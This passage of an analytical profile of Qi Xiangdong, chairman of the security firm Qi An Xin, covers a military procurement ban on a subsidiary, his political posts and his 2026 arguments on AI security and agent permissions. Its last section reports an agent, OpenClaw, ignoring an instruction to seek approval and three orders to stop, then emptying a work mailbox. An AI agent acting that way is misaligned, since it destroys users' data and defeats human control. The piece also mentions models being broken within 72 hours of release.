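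Employees lost out as well. In August 2026 Qi An Xin's board cancelled 3.8 million share options because the company had missed its 2025 performance targets, and another 670,000 that had belonged to people who had left.

In December 2026 the procurement department of the armed forces' cyberspace force barred Legendsec, a subsidiary that accounted for most of the group's sales in 2019, from supplying the military with goods, engineering work and services until 3 December 2029. The department cited violations during a procurement project but did not describe them. 每日经济新闻's *奇安信：全资子公司被禁止参加全军采购活动3年* (2026) reported the ban on 4 December.

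Qi An Xin told shareholders that existing contracts would continue and that it could still develop and bid for military equipment. It expected some effect on its business but gave no figure for the sales at risk. The ban also covers other companies controlled or managed by Legendsec's legal representative, Wu Yunkun, who was president of Qi An Xin in 2023, but the company says its other subsidiaries are unaffected.

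For part of this difficult autumn, Qi also carried out the duties of board secretary, the officer who handles a Chinese listed company's disclosures and its dealings with investors and the exchange. He took them over when the previous secretary left and has since handed them on. 奇安信's *关于召开2026年第三季度业绩说明会的公告* (2026), a notice published on 2 December, names Yang Yi (杨益) as board secretary. He and Qi are due to answer investors' questions about the third quarter online on 10 December.

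## Public office and public positions on AI security

Qi is a member of the CPPCC National Committee and a vice-chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official body for private business. Neither post lets him make rules or spend public money, but both bring him into contact with officials whose departments buy what Qi An Xin sells. In 2026 he talked about AI in many of his public appearances.

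### The CPPCC and the business federation

The CPPCC first met in September 1949, just before the People's Republic was founded. In *在庆祝中国人民政治协商会议成立 75 周年大会上的讲话*, a speech for its 75th anniversary, Xi Jinping (习, 2024) described it as a political organisation led by the Communist Party. Parties, associations and people from all walks of life use it to consult on policy, exercise "democratic supervision" and discuss state affairs. It doesn't pass laws, which is the job of the National People's Congress. Both bodies meet each March.

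The current national committee, the fourteenth, has about 2,170 members and sits from March 2023 to March 2028. Members are approved by the standing committee of the outgoing CPPCC, not elected by the public. In Shanxi province, the outgoing standing committee chose 549 people for the provincial body in January 2023. China Daily's *New members selected for the 13th CPPCC Shanxi Committee* (2023) lists sound political views, a good public image and a strong wish to take part in public affairs among the new members' qualities. Zhang's *Environment gets new focus in advisory body* (2023) reports that the national list came out ten days later and divided the members into 34 groups. Some groups represent political parties, and others professions or organisations, including the business federation.

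Qi has probably belonged to this committee since March 2023, because most members serve the full term. He could have joined later, since the CPPCC also adds members during a term, and he may have sat on an earlier committee too. As a vice-chairman of the federation, he would most naturally sit in its group, but business people also sit in other groups.

The federation's current leadership dates from its December 2022 national congress, which elected an executive committee of 497 people, 373 of them from the private sector, according to Xinhua's *New executive committee of All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce elected* (2022). Qi's present term as vice-chairman probably began then.

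The federation represents private companies and the government to each other. In the budget document *上海市2023年市级单位预算* (2023), its Shanghai branch describes itself as a party-led organisation that helps the government manage and serve private business. The branch's duties include giving business people political education and recommending some of them for political positions. If the national federation works the same way, Qi's two posts are connected, and both are signs of official trust.

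As Qi An Xin's chairman, Qi signed a memorandum on cybersecurity with Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister for AI, on 16 July 2026, at a meeting in Shanghai that the Kazakh president attended. The plans include shared threat information, joint responses to attacks and an AI security laboratory, according to 证券时报's *奇安信与哈萨克斯坦人工智能和数字发展部签署合作备忘录* (2026). The same newspaper reported in April that Qi was also secretary of the company's party committee.

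### Two proposals in March 2026

CPPCC members submit many of their proposals around the annual session in March. A committee checks each proposal and passes the ones it accepts to the responsible ministry or agency, which has to answer the member in writing but doesn't have to act on the proposal.

Qi took two proposals to the 2026 session and summarised them in his part of *打造智能经济新形态,激发全域性增长潜力* (2026), an opinion page in the newspaper Global Times (环球时报). In the first, he asked for stronger cybersecurity wherever organisations use AI. Qi argued that existing protection was no longer adequate in four areas. He wanted security and oversight along the whole chain of an AI application, better protection of digital assets, tighter control of identities and permissions, and a stronger ability to repel attacks.

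Controlling permissions is especially important for AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks on their own. An agent that answers email needs access to the mailbox, and one that pays invoices needs access to the accounts. Anyone who takes over the agent gains the same access without stealing a password.

Qi's summary sets out aims but few measures. He doesn't name a ministry, a technical standard, a budget or a deadline, though the full proposal may include these. He wrote it during the session, before any ministry could have replied.

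The second proposal was to promote a "people-centred" entrepreneurial spirit, partly through more visits and exchanges among the CPPCC's business members. It was unrelated to security and fit his federation post better than his role at the company.

Qi linked the AI proposal to the government's annual work report, which called for "new forms of the intelligent economy" for the first time. He argued that security drives AI development, because attackers and defenders force each other to improve and AI can't advance without protection. He also argued that demand matters more to that development than the technology does, since only a few leading companies develop the basic models and the rest apply them to the needs of their industries.

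The second claim accurately describes the position of Qi An Xin, which builds security products on AI. The first is doubtful. Competition with attackers does improve security software, but companies have also adopted AI quickly without solving its security problems. Qi himself complained in November that new agents were opening factory networks that had been closed.

### The argument of June 2026

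On 22 June 2026 Qi An Xin's AI subsidiary began a week of product launches. In his opening speech Qi said that hackers had broken through two new models from the US company Anthropic within 72 hours of their release. 紫牛新闻's *告别“哪里漏补哪”* (2026) reports the claim but gives no source for it. Qi concluded that even the best models have security flaws and that cyberattacks have moved from the craft workshop to the industrial age.

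The first conclusion is hard to dispute. The second is about attackers in general, so an incident involving two models can't establish it. In Qi's comparison, a skilled attacker used to search for a flaw by hand, write a program to exploit it and adapt the program to each victim. If AI does much of this work, the same attacker can target many organisations at once, and people with less skill can carry out attacks too.

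Defenders can't speed up as easily as attackers. Once somebody finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, called a patch, and every customer has to test and install it. A hospital or power station can't always stop its machines to do this, and the makers of some older equipment no longer supply patches. Faster attacks therefore leave more organisations exposed for longer.

Qi therefore advised government bodies and companies to stop "chasing vulnerabilities" and learn to defend themselves with the vulnerabilities still in place, as 澎湃新闻's *奇安信AI安全系列新品发布周启幕* (2026) also reported. This is an old principle in security engineering, where designers often assume that an attacker will get past the first barrier and plan for what happens next. Patching is still necessary, and in November Qi still recommended using AI to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them.

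### AI for security and security of AI

Qi divides the subject into AI for security (安全智能), which uses AI to detect and respond to attacks, and security of AI (智能安全), which protects the models and agents themselves. In Xinhua's interview *专访齐向东* (2026), published on 3 July, he said that China had to make progress on both over the next five years. He also said that attacks using AI and flaws within AI had left many organisations wanting to use the technology but afraid to.

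Using AI for security and securing AI call for different work. A bank could use AI to sort through millions of security alerts without giving customers a chatbot or staff an agent, and it would then have little AI of its own to protect. Another bank might let an agent handle customer accounts while its security staff worked much as before, so it would mainly need to secure that agent. Most large organisations will probably need to do both, because any AI tool they install for defence also needs protection.

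The five products launched in June covered both tasks. In the interview, Qi listed a digital expert for threat analysis, a security platform for agents, a "digital employee" for security operations, an AI security gateway, and QAgent Fabric, which supports secure software development inside companies. Judging by their names, the digital expert and digital employee use AI for defence, while the agent platform and gateway protect AI systems.

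紫牛新闻 describes only the threat analysis expert in any detail. Security staff ask it questions in ordinary language. It can assess whether a file or internet address is a sign of a break-in, help trace where malware came from, and analyse long-running campaigns by skilled groups. Qi An Xin opened it for free public testing on launch day. Neither 紫牛新闻 nor Qi in the July interview gave test results for any of the five, such as how many attacks they stopped or how often they raised false alarms.

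### Built-in security as the remedy

Qi's general answer is built-in security, which means designing defences into an organisation's systems instead of adding them after somebody finds a flaw. In July he applied the idea to cities, saying that governments and operators of critical infrastructure had to give up protection that was isolated, static and dependent on manual work. He wanted different security plans for settings such as transport and health care, control over data from beginning to end, and a built-in system covering the whole city.

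He gave the fullest technical account on 19 November, in a speech to an industrial internet conference. According to 人民邮电报's *奇安信集团董事长齐向东：一体化安全，让“5G+工业互联网”长出智能免疫力* (2026), he began with four risks:

- AI models that find flaws make attacks more efficient, so ransomware can now threaten a company's survival and not just its finances.
- AI makes attacks more intense and gives attackers more places to enter, including through suppliers.
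- Agents hold many permissions in one place and have 14 kinds of security problem.
- Missing patches leave traditional defences weak against industrialised attacks.

Factories usually run one network for office email and records and another for the machines. In the past they protected the machines mainly by keeping the two networks apart, either physically or through gateways that restricted traffic between them. Digital management and 5G equipment have now connected the two, and AI agents that plan production or control equipment need further connections. An attacker who gets into an office computer may therefore be able to reach the machines.

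Qi proposed a defence in three layers, which he calls "three-in-one" and had also recommended in June. The lowest layer consists of security products on computers, in data centres and at the edges of the network. Above them, a command centre collects their reports, assesses the situation and directs each product's response. The top layer supplies information about attackers and their methods. If an attacker gets past one product, the command centre can alert the others, so that the attacker faces another obstacle at each further step.

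The plan treats an agent as another device to protect, like a laptop or an industrial computer. In data centres, it puts models and the tools that agents use behind a zero-trust service, one of the technologies that Qi An Xin's share listing was meant to fund. Large industrial groups would run one command centre at headquarters and others at their subsidiaries, with AI agents helping the staff.

The design handles missing patches better than a single barrier could. An old machine with a known flaw is less dangerous if the attacker can't reach it, or if the command centre notices the attempt. But the command centre is an attractive target, because it can send commands to everything below it. The newspaper's account of the speech doesn't address this risk or the cost of building such a system.

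### Advice from a seller

Qi's recommendations would enlarge Qi An Xin's market. He made the June argument at the start of a launch of five products, and his Global Times article praised the company's security robot and announced which agent problems the company would work on next. The November plan calls for protective software on computers, zero-trust systems, command centres and information about threats, all of which the company offers. In July he advised the largest cities to build city-wide security centres and cited Beijing's Xicheng district, where Qi An Xin had helped set one up, as a model.

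Much is at stake for Qi An Xin, which is losing money, and for Qi, who owns about a quarter of it. The company's shares rose by 11.8% on 8 July 2026, the same day ministries warned about a security risk in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Analysts quoted by 证券时报 cited reasons including stricter compliance rules, demand for AI security, technical advances and the high valuations of foreign competitors. With several causes involved, it is impossible to say how much the warning contributed, but official concern about AI can clearly benefit the company.

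His earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. According to 奇安信, he told a Beijing forum in May 2023 that cybersecurity had entered a golden age and that the industry would see explosive growth centred on data security. His company's revenue grew only slightly that year and fell sharply the next. One company's sales don't measure a whole industry, but as chairman of a leading supplier, he was well placed to see the slowdown coming.

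Zhou Hongyi, Qi's former partner, is also a CPPCC member and has a similar conflict of interest. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) reported that in March 2026 he proposed a framework for the AI industry that included agent platforms and AI-powered security. The CPPCC recruits people for their experience in a field, and those who know an industry best often own part of it. Officials know who wrote such a proposal, but they still need advice from people who have no financial interest in it.

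In April 2026 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin met other experts at the Royal Society in London. In a joint statement, they warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill and no state backing could acquire some of the cyberattack methods states use within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They saw an unprecedented risk to critical infrastructure.

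The statement supports the central point of Qi's June speech, that AI puts powerful attacks within reach of more people. But it is an expert forecast, not a count of past attacks. The scientists called on governments to work together against the spread of these methods, while Qi tells each organisation to strengthen its own defences. These approaches are compatible, but the scientists' warning is not evidence that Qi An Xin's products work.

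Qi's case for integration needs the closest scrutiny because connecting every product to one command centre favours large companies that sell the whole range. Layers of defence are sensible whoever supplies them, and a customer could get much of the same benefit by requiring products from different suppliers to exchange information in a common format. It could also start with cheaper steps, such as keeping offline copies of its data and giving agents fewer permissions. Few customers have so far acted on the AI part of Qi's argument, and the company's AI orders are still tiny compared with its revenue. The company is nevertheless expanding further into AI. In November it widened its platform for security start-ups to cover AI in general, according to 证券时报's *奇安信：安全创客汇升级为“AI创客汇* (2026).

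### Agents that ignore orders

In 2026 Qi spoke mainly about cyber risk, but he came close to the question of human control over AI once, in the March article. He wrote that AI was becoming "superhuman" and that this was the main source of its new risks. His example was OpenClaw, an agent that works through its user's own accounts. According to Qi, a safety director at Meta asked it to tidy a mailbox and told it not to act without approval, but it ignored that instruction and three urgent orders to stop, and emptied the work mailbox.

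This was a small-scale failure of control, not a cyberattack in the usual sense, because no attacker was involved. Qi agreed with Elon Musk's comment that people were giving OpenClaw "root" access (unlimited rights over a computer) to their whole lives. He concluded that security companies had to make agents safe so that people and businesses could use more of them.

In the July interview and the November speech, he again described agents as a security problem, with too many permissions and too many weaknesses. He did not discuss whether more capable systems might resist correction, or whether developers should limit what they build. The controls he recommends would help in a case like the mailbox one by denying the agent permission to delete messages, but they would not make it obey an order to stop.
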